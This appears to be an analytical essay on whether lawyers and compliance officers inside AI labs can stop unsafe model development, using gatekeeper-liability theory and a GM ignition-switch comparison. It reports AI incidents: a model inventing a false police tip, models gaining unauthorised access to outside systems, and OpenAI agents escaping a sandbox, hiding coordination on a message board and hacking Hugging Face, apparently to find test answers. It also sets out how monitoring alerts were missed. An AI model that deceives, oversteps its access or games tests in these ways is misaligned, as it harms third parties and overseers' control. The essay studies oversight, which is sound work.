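# Can In-House Lawyers and Compliance Officers Act as Safety Gatekeepers Inside AI Labs?

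## What lawyers and compliance officers do inside an AI company

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. These companies employ lawyers, who advise them on the law, and compliance officers, who make sure the companies follow the law and their own rules. In other industries, lawmakers have often relied on such staff to keep companies from harming the public. Whether they could do the same at an AI lab depends first on what their jobs are.

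### The jobs

The general counsel heads a company's legal department and is responsible for lawsuits, contracts, dealings with regulators, and advice to the chief executive and the board. Most of the people in the department are in-house lawyers, who are employed by the company and have it as their only client. They represent the company itself, not the chief executive or the public.

Outside law firms do much of the same work, but they know only what the company brings to them. Molly Kovite, general counsel of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, made this point in a 2026 guide for AI safety organisations considering hiring a lawyer. Someone inside the company can notice a legal problem that nobody had thought to ask about, which is probably the best reason to look to in-house lawyers for restraint. Kovite's other reasons for hiring one suggest less restraint, because an in-house lawyer learns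 how much risk the organisation will bear, fits the advice to it, and pushes back when an outside firm is too cautious. She would be wary of a candidate who tends to react "as though risk is a moral rather than legal issue". She offers all this as one lawyer's opinion, and her employer does not train models. Still, a lawyer who fits her description will ask what risks a dangerous experiment creates for the company, and may well regard its other risks as someone else's responsibility.

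OpenAI's legal department grew in response to regulators and lawsuits. Che Chang joined in 2021 as the company's second lawyer and became general counsel in July 2023. By October 2025 he led about 90 lawyers in a company of 3,000 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). Privacy investigations came first, and in March 2023 Italy's regulator forced OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline there. Then authors and The New York Times sued over copyright, six cases arrived within about six months, and the company looked for copyright specialists.

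A product lawyer, or "product counsel", advises the people building a product on what the law allows while they build it. At an AI lab, the product can be the model itself. OpenAI's job posting *Counsel, Product (Research)* describes a lawyer who helps researchers "plan, develop, and align models" (aligning a model means training it to behave as its developers intend). Anthropic's *Research Counsel* advises on data, training pipelines, and the evaluation and launch of models, while its *Product Counsel, Safety* gives legal support to the safety and security teams. So some lawyers at both companies work closely with research, well before there is a product to sell.

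A compliance officer writes policies, trains staff on them, checks that people follow them, keeps records for regulators and investigates breaches. Many compliance officers are lawyers, but they need not be, and it is hard to tell from the title "compliance officer" alone whether the job involves AI models. Anthropic's Corporate Compliance Officer handles bribery, gifts, conflicts of interest, staff concerns about misconduct, and internal investigations. Its AI Compliance Officer, based in Dublin, runs the company's programme for complying with laws on advanced AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, and regularly briefs the board on the programme's status and risks.

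Both posts belong to the Integrity & Compliance department, which also covers sanctions, export controls, privacy and content moderation. Anthropic's *Head of Integrity & Compliance*, the posting for the department's leader, describes the job as helping colleagues keep promises they have already made, in a way that lets them stay focused on the mission. It emphasizes being useful to the people doing the work, though keeping a promise can mean stopping that work.

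The two professions overlap at OpenAI. Its *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* is a legal department post for a lawyer who leads compliance with AI and online-safety laws. Its *Compliance Counsel* is a post on a compliance team that works alongside the legal department.

### Legal advice, compliance checks and safety work

Suppose a model still in training turns out to be good at breaking into computers. A lawyer will ask which laws apply, whom the company has to tell, and who could sue if something went wrong. The lawyer then gives advice, but managers can usually decide to take the risk anyway. A compliance officer will ask whether staff ran the tests the company's procedures require at this point, and whether the records would satisfy a regulator. A safety researcher will ask how good the model really is at breaking in, whether it would do so without being told to, and whether the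 safeguards would hold.

Lawyers and compliance officers usually can't measure how dangerous an AI system is on their own, so they depend on what researchers tell them. Anthropic prefers, but does not require, that its AI compliance officer be familiar with how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed, and it accepts candidates with a non-technical background.

All three kinds of work involve the safety framework, a lab's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a danger threshold. A typical framework names a few severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. For each danger, it sets a level of capability that counts as alarming and specifies how staff test for it. It also lists what the company will do if a model reaches that level, such as tighten security against theft of the model, block certain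 kinds of answers, or hold the model back until better safeguards are ready. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, but because the company must follow what it publishes, a compliance officer has something definite to check.

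Anthropic divides this work among several teams. A Responsible Scaling team works on the framework. Regulatory Legal leads on strategy towards regulators and analyses where the company falls short of new laws. The AI compliance officer, as Anthropic describes the post, owns the "controls" (procedures such as a required review or a log) and matches each one to a legal obligation. Some are "second-line" controls, a risk-management term for checks by people who do not do the underlying work. The officer also does a good deal of testing of these procedures, while others test the model.

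Legal advice can also be kept more secret than the other two kinds of work. Legal privilege protects confidential communications seeking or giving legal advice from disclosure to courts and investigators. It attaches to the advice rather than the person. Kovite gives the example of a lawyer who also handles personnel matters. Her conversations are privileged when she acts as a lawyer but not when she acts as a personnel adviser, and it is sometimes hard to tell which role she was in. The same doubt must arise when a lawyer carries out a compliance check. Kovite thinks people worry too much about this, because most matters never come near a lawsuit. That reassurance is reasonable for a small non-profit but less so for OpenAI, which has been a defendant almost continuously since 2023.

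### From training run to release

Lawyers get involved early in building a model, starting with its data. Anthropic has advertised for a lawyer to advise its researchers on which data they may use, and its computing team on privacy, copyright and moving data across borders. These are old legal questions, with plenty of case law and many people ready to sue.

During the training run that follows, thousands of chips adjust the model for weeks or months until it predicts text well. Developers then train it further, often by setting it tasks and rewarding success, and in this phase the model may already be running code and using software tools. Anthropic's research lawyers advise on the training pipeline, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of these jobs don't make clear whether either company requires legal approval before a run can start. The one sign-off mentioned in the duties of Anthropic's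 AI compliance officer is the legal department's approval of staff course material that conveys a legal position.

Internal testing overlaps with training. Technical staff measure what the model can do, try to provoke bad behaviour, and sometimes let it act inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else. Lawyers may advise on how to set up these tests, but the technical staff who run them normally see the results first and decide what is worth telling anyone else.

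After that, and often well before the public gets the model, employees start using it for their own work, including research on the next model. Legal and compliance staff are probably least involved at this stage, because there is no customer, contract or launch date, and so there are few of the usual reasons to call a product lawyer. Yet a model in internal use may have wider access to the company's own systems than any customer would give it to theirs.

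Legal staff are most involved at public release. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI Product* advises on model launches together with the safety, security and privacy teams, and also handles customer data and commercial partnerships. OpenAI's video app Sora 2 gives some idea of how much this involvement can achieve. When the app launched in 2025, users could put copyrighted characters in their videos unless the owners opted out. Film studios protested, and three days after the launch Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI would switch to asking owners first. Chang told Bloomberg Law that the company had consulted rights holders beforehand and that the process had been deliberate. That may be true, but even at this stage, and in a familiar area of law, the company launched first and changed the rule later. Chang also said that technical teams listen to his lawyers and that "we'll put our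 foot down when we need to", but he gave no example of a project that they had stopped.

### Who holds the posts

OpenAI appointed a chief compliance officer in October 2024, nearly two years after it released ChatGPT. Scott Schools was the first person in the post, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Former Uber Executive as Chief Compliance Officer* (2024). He had been chief ethics and compliance officer at Uber and, before that, a senior official at the US Justice Department. OpenAI (2024) announced that he would "collaborate with our Board of Directors" but did not say whom he would report to. Chang, the general counsel, welcomed him in the announcement and spoke of strengthening "our team", which may mean that compliance reports to the legal department or may just be courtesy. A business directory, The Official Board's *Scott Schools*, still listed him in the post in mid-2026.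 Chang was general counsel as of October 2025, and his interview with Bloomberg Law does not cover whom he reports to.

Anthropic has an extra layer at the top, a chief legal officer above the general counsel. Brian Israel, general counsel from 2022, now holds the higher post. Jeffrey Bleich, a former US ambassador to Australia, became general counsel in August 2025 and reported to Israel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Taps New General Counsel Amid AI Firm’s Funding Push* (2025). Elena Leichty, who had headed commercial legal work, replaced him a year later. Bleich moved to a diplomatic role in which he still reports to Israel, according to 杨's *Anthropic加速IPO筹备*, a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg. Leichty presumably reports to Israel too, as Bleich did when he was general counsel. The AI compliance officer reports to the head of Integrity & Compliance, whose superior Anthropic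 did not name when it advertised the head's job. The AI compliance officer, the specialist in AI law, is therefore at least two levels below the chief executive, although the regular presentations to the board shorten the distance somewhat.

Aparna Sridhar, a deputy general counsel at Anthropic who leads about a dozen lawyers, described their outlook in an interview with Mehta (2026), *Redefining the In-House Role in the AI Era*. She said that her lawyers ask whether something is right for the company's mission "even if a conventional company wouldn't go there", and that Anthropic has been open to regulation that could expose it to more enforcement. A lawyer who takes a safety mission seriously can appeal to that mission as well as to the law. But the same attitude could just as easily lead a lawyer to excuse a risk that a conventional lawyer would refuse, and the interview doesn't show which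 happens more often. Mehta is a partner at a law firm that represents Anthropic, and the interview appeared as sponsored content.

At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, by contrast, the chief legal officer is also responsible for other businesses. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, and Meta makes most of its money from advertising on its social networks. At all three, the lawyer who knows most about a given training run is likely to be several levels below the chief legal officer.

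### Unsafe development

Unsafe development means work on a model, at any stage, that creates a serious risk of harm to people, whether or not it is illegal. A lab can do harm by releasing a dangerous model, but also by training or testing a model that escapes its sandbox, leaving a powerful model open to theft, or giving such a model broad access to the company's systems before anyone knows how it behaves. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training for the second time in September 2026, after its AI agents had again escaped from a sandbox.

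A legal department can do its ordinary job well, winning lawsuits, filing reports on time and wording the terms of service so carefully that the company is seldom liable, while a dangerous training run continues. Avoiding lawsuits sometimes makes the company safer, but a safety gatekeeper has to do more. In-house lawyers and compliance officers can fill that role only if they can get an AI lab to change, delay or stop unsafe work on a model, during training, testing and internal use as well as at release. They would have to find out about the work in time, have grounds to object, be willing to object, and reach someone with the power to stop it, who would then have to use that power.

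## What a gatekeeper is and when one can work

Since the 1980s, legal scholars have studied how lawmakers can prevent wrongdoing by putting pressure on someone other than the wrongdoer. Most of their examples are outsiders who serve many companies, such as auditors, banks and law firms, and most of the wrongdoing is financial fraud. An employee of an AI lab fits the theory imperfectly, but it still explains why so many separate conditions must be met before a lawyer's objection stops a training run.

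### Withholding cooperation

The law mostly punishes whoever did the harm. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) considers people who are "not the primary authors or beneficiaries of misconduct" but could have prevented it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent client, or employers who hire illegal immigrants. It defines gatekeeper liability as a legal penalty on people or firms that can stop or hinder misconduct by "withholding their cooperation" from wrongdoers. A gatekeeper's power therefore depends on the wrongdoer needing that cooperation. For example, a company needs an auditor's signature on its accounts to sell shares to the public, so an auditor can hold up the sale by refusing to sign, without persuading anyone.

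Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers, who can prevent misconduct by refusing to help with it, from whistleblowers, who report it to someone else. A clerk who finds false figures in a company's accounts can't stop its share sale by refusing to type them up, but can call the regulator. A whistleblower needs information and a listener with the power to act, while a gatekeeper, such as an auditor, must be hard to do without. The same person can play both roles. The distinction matters particularly for lawyers, because their duty of confidentiality limits what they may tell outsiders but leaves them free to stop helping.

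Kraakman's (1998) survey *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* compares a gatekeeper's power to refuse its services to a suspect client with an employer's power to threaten to fire a suspect employee. An in-house lawyer who objects to a project is in a weak position, because the company whose conduct is in question is also the employer and can threaten to fire the lawyer. Kraakman adds that gatekeeping against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around" honest gatekeepers by turning to more obliging ones. To get around an in-house lawyer, a company may only have to ask another lawyer in the same department or leave the objector out of the next meeting, whereas replacing an auditor who refuses means finding another audit firm and explaining the change.

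Managers who are making an honest mistake are less likely to look for a more obliging lawyer. A research director who underestimates a model's ability to break out of its sandbox may be glad of the warning. Much unsafe AI development is probably closer to this than to fraud. But a director who is confident that the risk is small can also seek a second opinion in good faith, and will usually find one that agrees.

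### Lending a reputation

John Coffee, a scholar of securities law, defined a gatekeeper more narrowly, as "a reputational intermediary who provides verification or certification services to investors" (quoted in Partnoy, 2004, *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*). Investors can't check a company's accounts themselves. They rely on an auditor because the auditor has a reputation to lose.

A gatekeeper firm has the most reason to protect its reputation when it has many clients. Suppose an audit firm has 500 clients that each pay $2 million a year. If it approves one client's false accounts, it keeps that client's $2 million a year. If the fraud comes to light and the other clients leave, it loses nearly $1 billion a year. Even a fairly small chance of discovery should deter such a firm from approving false accounts.

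An in-house lawyer has only one client, so refusing to go along puts the lawyer's whole income at risk, and being strict protects no business with other clients. Investors and the public don't see the lawyer's judgments, so the lawyer has no public record of honesty that could make the company more credible. In-house lawyers do have reputations among future employers, but a reputation for stopping projects may not help them. Kovite's hiring advice, for example, favors lawyers who push back against excessive caution.

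Reputation has often failed to keep outside gatekeepers honest too. Partnoy argued that a rational firm treats its good name like any other asset and will use it up when the profit is large enough. He thought gatekeepers had done their job "abysmally" in the decade before he wrote, which included the collapse of the energy company Enron. Even when a large firm has many clients, individuals in it may depend on one client almost as much as an employee depends on an employer. Kim (2011), in *Naked Self-Interest?*, described the case of Joseph Collins, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown whose biggest client was the commodities broker Refco. According to the prosecutor, Refco brought the firm more than $40 million, and Collins helped its executives hide their debts. Collins said that he hadn't known and that monitoring the client's transactions wasn't his job. A jury convicted him of fraud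 in 2009.

A company can also hire an adviser for its reputation without giving the adviser much reason to protect that reputation. Outside compliance advisers are the law firms and consultants that help companies design and check their compliance programmes. In *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), Eckstein and Shapira found that these advisers play a large part in corporate compliance but rarely have to answer for failures. Enforcement authorities often treat a company more leniently because it relied on outside experts. If the advice was bad, a legal doctrine called *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault") can block the company from suing the adviser, on the ground that a wrongdoer can't recover from someone who shared in the wrong.

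*Compliance Gatekeepers* says the gap between what people expect of such advisers and what the advisers deliver may be "a feature rather than a bug". A company might be content with an adviser who impresses the authorities and doesn't get in the way. Eckstein and Shapira would give companies credit for outside advice only if the adviser faces a real threat of liability, or at least has to work in the open. They would also let shareholders see more of the advisers' work. When an AI lab points to an outside review of its safety framework, people should likewise ask what the reviewer would lose by being wrong and who would find out.

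An in-house compliance department can give similar false comfort. Outsiders may take its existence as evidence that someone is checking, though they cannot see what it checked or what happened to its objections.

### When a penalty on the gatekeeper makes sense

Penalising people for other people's misconduct is costly and somewhat unfair, so Kraakman set four conditions for it:

- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that the law can realistically impose on the wrongdoers don't deter it.
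- Potential gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Whether direct penalties deter an AI lab depends on the harm. A large lab can pay for copyright infringement, so the threat of a lawsuit should have some effect. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could do damage worth many times the company's assets, and a company can't pay more than it has. Penalties on the company also work badly when its executives act in their own interest. Kraakman's survey cites work by Jennifer Arlen and William Carney on managers who mislead investors to save their jobs when the firm is close to bankruptcy. Fines on a firm that may not survive do little to restrain them. Executives who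 believe they must win a race or lose everything might likewise care little about a fine that arrives years later.

Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, reduces Kraakman's conditions to three (efficacy, cost and incentive) and gives the one about gatekeepers' own incentives nearly the opposite meaning. In Huang's version, a good gatekeeper should already have some motive to prevent misconduct, because the state then spends less on making sure the gatekeeper does the job. The two versions are compatible if the ideal candidate has some motive but not enough. That seems to describe many lawyers at AI labs, who would suffer from a disaster like everyone else but whose pay and promotion depend on the managers they would have to oppose.

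Partnoy and Coffee both wanted strict liability for audit firms, meaning that a firm would pay if its client's accounts turned out to be false, however careful it had been. Courts would then not need to inquire at length into how much care was enough. Coffee would have capped the payment at some multiple (ten, for example) of the most the firm had recently earned from that client in a year. Partnoy preferred a minimum percentage of the client's liability. Either plan would make the audit firm a kind of insurer. Neither author proposed this for lawyers, and it would work badly for an employee, because a penalty of ten years' salary would ruin most lawyers but would be negligible next to the harm from a catastrophe.

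Assaf Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) examines how strict liability affects innocent clients. Suppose a gatekeeper has 100 clients, of whom five are frauds, and strict liability costs it $1 million for each fraud. If it can tell which five are dangerous, it can turn them away or charge them more, and the liability works as lawmakers intended. If it can't, it has to raise every client's fee by $50,000, and some honest clients will leave because the service is no longer worth the price. If 50 leave, the increase doubles to $100,000 for each remaining client, which drives out more honest clients until perhaps only the frauds remain. Strict liability is therefore most efficient where gatekeepers can distinguish harmful clients from harmless ones. Where they can't, a rule that penalises only carelessness or knowing help is safer.

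An in-house lawyer can't spread the cost over 100 clients, but can ask the company for higher pay or a promise to cover any penalty. Kraakman notes that companies with enough money routinely protect their managers through insurance and such promises, though the law sometimes forbids it. With that protection, the company bears the penalty, and the threat of it restrains the lawyer very little. If the law forbids the protection, the lawyer may become too cautious. Kraakman's survey credits Bruce Chapman with the worry that managers who face personal liability will "overcomply" to protect themselves. A lawyer who could lose a house over one bad training run, and would lose nothing by blocking ten good ones, might object to all of them. Managers would then learn to ignore the objections or stop consulting the lawyer.

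A gatekeeper's incentives also depend on how regulators enforce the law against the company. Huang compares many small penalties with a few large ones. Suppose a regulator catches one violation in ten and fines the company $10 million, an average of $1 million per violation. It could get the same average by catching one in a hundred and fining the company $100 million. Now add a gatekeeper who must pay $1 million whenever the regulator catches a violation that the gatekeeper should have blocked. The gatekeeper's expected cost of ignoring a violation is $100,000 under the first policy and $10,000 under the second. So high fines and rare inspections can leave the company's incentives about the same while weakening the gatekeeper's. For gatekeepers whose duty is to report rather than block, Huang finds that the effect could go either way, because a large fine also makes the wrongdoer more afraid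 of being reported. Regulators who want help from lawyers inside AI labs therefore have some reason to fund inspections as well as raise fines.

Even a well-designed gatekeeper liability rule may not be worth having. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) noted that such liability only supplements penalties on the individuals and companies that did wrong. Justifying it requires showing that the combination deters misconduct at lower cost than direct penalties alone, which Tuch thought was difficult and perhaps impossible. He did not show that direct penalties work better. But under his argument, anyone who wants to penalise a lab's lawyers before trying larger penalties on the lab and its executives bears the burden of proof.

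Tuch made the point while reviewing a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to have gatekeepers report their suspicions to a regulator, as banks do with money laundering. A gatekeeper who reported in good faith would get immunity from later claims. Because suspicion is enough to trigger the duty, it applies before the gatekeeper has become too involved to object, and it is harder to escape blame by not looking. But the immunity is hard to get right. Broad immunity gives a bank that has reported its suspicions less reason to keep investigating, while under narrow immunity the report may make things worse for the bank, because it proves that the bank had seen warning signs. Tuch supported the proposal anyway, and suggested that gatekeepers working on the same deal should also share information with each other, since each may have information that looks harmless on its own.

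### Five conditions for an employee

Kraakman's conditions about direct penalties and private incentives concern whether lawmakers should enlist gatekeepers at all. His conditions about detection and reliable prevention concern whether gatekeepers would succeed. That question also applies to lawyers and compliance officers who object voluntarily, with no legal penalty for silence. For an employee of an AI lab, the detection and prevention conditions break down into five.

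Detection requires the employee to learn about the work while there is still time to change it. An auditor has to see the accounts to do the audit, but a lawyer may never hear about an internal test. Detection also requires a standard for what counts as misconduct. The law already defines securities fraud, so the theory covers this requirement only briefly. A dangerous training run may break no law, and the lawyer then needs some other ground to object, such as the company's own safety framework.

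Reliable prevention requires a gatekeeper who is willing to object and able to make the objection effective. An auditor can do this by refusing to sign, because the client needs the signature. If a training run can go ahead without a lawyer's approval, the lawyer's objection has to reach someone with the power to stop the run, and that person has to act on it. A company could remove this dependence on a second person by giving a lawyer or compliance officer the authority to halt the run.

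A gatekeeper can fail most of the time even if each of these five conditions usually holds. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each condition holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. All five then hold in about 33% of cases (0.8⁵), so the gatekeeper fails to stop about two dangerous projects in three. To stop four in five, each condition would have to hold about 96% of the time. If willingness held only 50% of the time and the other four conditions still held 80% of the time, the gatekeeper would stop about 20% of dangerous projects.

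The conditions are unlikely to be independent, which can change the result a great deal. A company where managers welcome bad news tends to inform its lawyers early, reward them for objecting and act on what they say. Suppose half of all labs are like this, with each condition holding 95% of the time, while in the other half each holds 65% of the time. The average for each condition is still 80%, but all five now hold in about 44% of cases (77% in the first group and 12% in the second). In the extreme case, where the conditions always hold or fail together, the gatekeeper succeeds 80% of the time.

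The correlation can also run the other way. A company's most capable model yet will probably attract the lawyers' attention, but it is also the one executives least want to delay. If lawyers mostly find out in cases where nobody will stop, the overall chance of success drops below 33%. With five conditions that each fail a fifth of the time, it could in principle fall to zero, if exactly one of them failed in every case.

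Counting each condition only among the cases where the earlier ones held avoids the assumption of independence. For example, one figure would be how often lawyers object when they know about the work and have a ground to object. If all five figures measured this way are 80%, all five conditions hold in about 33% of cases, whatever the correlations. These figures are also more useful in practice, though AI labs don't publish them.

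Adding gatekeepers helps less when they all have to persuade the same person. If two lawyers each had an independent 33% chance of stopping a project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 55%. But if all the lawyers had to convince the same chief executive, who acts on a well-founded objection four times in five, the chance of stopping the project could not exceed 80%, however many lawyers there were.

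A 33% gatekeeper would still be worth having unless the company or its regulator relaxed other safeguards because it thought the lawyers would stop dangerous projects. Stopping one such project in three would be a considerable achievement, and some managers may drop a risky plan because they expect an objection.

### An auditor, a lawyer and an engineer

An outside auditor fits both definitions. Laby (2006), in *Differentiating Gatekeepers*, calls the auditor of a public company the archetype of an independent gatekeeper. US law requires such companies to have an independent accountant audit their accounts, so the auditor has something the company needs and also vouches for the company to investors. Laby quotes a 1984 Supreme Court decision that gives the auditor "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client" and contrasts this with the lawyer's role as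 confidential adviser and advocate. But a financial auditor has no particular reason to look at a training run, and a lab whose accounts are accurate can still train a dangerous model.

The in-house lawyer mostly falls outside Coffee's definition, since the company's investors don't hear the lawyer's advice and so can't rely on it. Coffee did want lawyers to carry some gatekeeping duties in securities matters, though on easier terms than auditors. Under Kraakman's definition, whether the lawyer is a gatekeeper depends on the task. The lawyer is one for any step the company can't take without the lawyer's approval, such as filing a document or signing a contract, because the lawyer can withhold that approval. If researchers can start a run without asking, the lawyer can withhold only advice, which doesn't stop the run. OpenAI's and Anthropic's job descriptions don't make clear whether the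 lawyer's approval is required.

Scholars have stretched the definition to cover the lawyer's position. In *Inside Lawyers*, Kim (2016) favours gatekeeping duties for in-house lawyers and describes a gatekeeper as an intermediary who can prevent harm to the securities markets "by disrupting the misconduct" of the client's managers. Kim adapted this from Kraakman but dropped the part about withholding cooperation. Under this wording, a lawyer who takes a concern to the board can qualify even if nobody needed the lawyer's signature. The American Bar Association's task force on corporate responsibility resisted the label, writing in 2003 that a corporation's lawyers are not gatekeepers "in the same fashion as public accounting firms". That seems factually right, whatever one thinks their duties should be.

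An engineer who refuses to start a training run that she thinks is dangerous vouches to nobody, so Coffee's definition excludes her. But she is closer than the lawyer to what Kraakman described, because she is withholding cooperation that the company needs to start the run. Her refusal might delay the run by weeks if only one other person understands the system, or by a few minutes if fifty colleagues can type the same command. One could object that an engineer who built the run is one of the wrongdoers and not a third party, but this applies less to someone who only operates the machines, and it applies to some lawyers too.

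Van Loo argues in *A Public Calling for Private Employees* that society depends heavily on ordinary employees to restrain their companies, but that the law gives them little support and leaves whistleblowing as an ethical employee's main option. An engineer working on a training run has the technical knowledge and may be able to delay the work. But she may not know whether the run breaks a law or a published commitment, and she may have no regular way of reaching the board. A lawyer is more likely to know the rules and have access to the board. Tuch suggests that banks and law firms acting as gatekeepers on the same deal share what they know, and this suggestion suits engineers and lawyers inside a lab at least as well.

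## Whether they find out in time, and what legal secrecy hides

Lawyers and compliance officers can fail to act on a danger because nobody at the company has noticed it, because engineers have noticed it but haven't told the lawyers, or because the lawyers know about it but use what they know only to defend the company. Closer contact between lawyers and engineers can help only with the second problem.

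### When nobody has noticed

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description in one case. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam, and the police never forwarded it to homicide investigators.

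Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip, which it found on September 28, and another nine to report it to the police on October 7. The police called this "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. As far as anyone has disclosed, nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip during the 72 days, so nobody could have told a lawyer. The nine days are different, because deciding whom to notify and how soon is ordinary legal work. Some of that time presumably went into establishing what had happened.

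Anthropic disclosed the tip together with several other cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind a fee or an access check, and getting around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

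A more serious incident went unnoticed for longer. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model writes and does, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as severe as these four.

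Evidence of the January incident sat in Anthropic's records for about seven months. If a lawyer had asked in March whether any model had broken into an outside system, the honest answer would have been "not that we know of". Lawyers can't read 481 million transcripts, but they can insist that someone search them, much as they make a company search its email when it faces a lawsuit. They can also ask which records the search left out. The missing transcripts turned up while staff were preparing to hand records to outsiders. That may not be a coincidence, because people tend to check their records more carefully when someone else is about to read them.

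### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox during internal tests of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were apparently looking for answers to the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. Only a small number of employees used the model, and lawyers are probably least involved at that stage.

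OpenAI's technical report gives a more complicated, and in some ways more worrying, sequence of events than a common account in which the company learned of the attack from the victim. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the incident, attributes that common account to OpenAI itself.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
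|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
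| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led investigators to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected | OpenAI stopped the tests, contacted Hugging Face and recognised the connection |

The agents compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, and OpenAI took about a week to connect its own models to the attack. It made the connection after an alert from its own monitoring, and information from Hugging Face helped confirm it. By then, some staff had known for weeks that agents were getting around their restrictions. The late-May sighting came more than six weeks before the break-in, and the June 27 alert two weeks before. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

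The June 27 decision is the one where a lawyer might have helped. An engineer who traces strange activity to a hacking test may reasonably conclude that the model is doing what the test requires. A lawyer is more likely to ask whose computers the agents can reach and whether the owners have agreed. In May, agents in another experiment had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials. Doing that without permission raises an obvious legal question, even for a lawyer who can't follow the technical details. But someone would have had to tell the lawyer, and the engineers may not have thought of the activity as a legal matter.

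OpenAI has since changed how it handles such alerts. Automated monitors read a model's reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't confirm that an alert is false within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

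Half an hour leaves little time to consult a lawyer, and an engineer shouldn't need one to stop a dangerous test. Lawyers and compliance officers could be more useful reviewing staff decisions to let work continue. If a compliance officer had received a daily list of these decisions, the one from June 27 would have arrived about 13 days before the break-in. The officer might have agreed with the engineers, but a second person would have had to consider the decision, with more time and perhaps knowing what another team had seen in May.

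Lawyers were closely involved in the response. OpenAI named outside lawyers, and experts hired to assist them, among its key partners. By September 30, the company had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Some critics say it was still too slow to tell the public. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors (2026), accuses OpenAI of keeping at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman replied about the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Once a company knows about an incident, its lawyers influence how quickly outsiders hear about it, at least where no law sets a reporting deadline.

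### What General Motors' lawyers had on file

Lawyers at General Motors (GM) had been handling accidents involving a defective ignition switch for years before the company recalled the cars in 2014. The switch, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and some other GM cars, turned too easily. It could slip out of position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine, cut power to the steering and brakes, and kept the airbags from deploying in a crash. In June 2014, Insurance Journal (2014) reported that the defect was linked to at least 13 deaths. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

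GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (Valukas, 2014) summarises his findings for the US Senate. Engineers had known about the stalling from the start but did not consider it a safety problem. Those who investigated it in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail too, so they debated whether a repair was worth the cost. They therefore had no safety warning to give the lawyers at that stage.

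In 2006, the engineer who had approved the faulty switch approved a stronger one without changing the part number. Investigators later couldn't understand why newer cars had so many fewer accidents, since the switch was supposedly the same. By 2011, GM staff knew that airbags were repeatedly failing in Cobalts and that the switch might be the cause. But nobody took the switches apart and compared them until 2013, when an outside expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer did. GM then took another ten months to recall the car.

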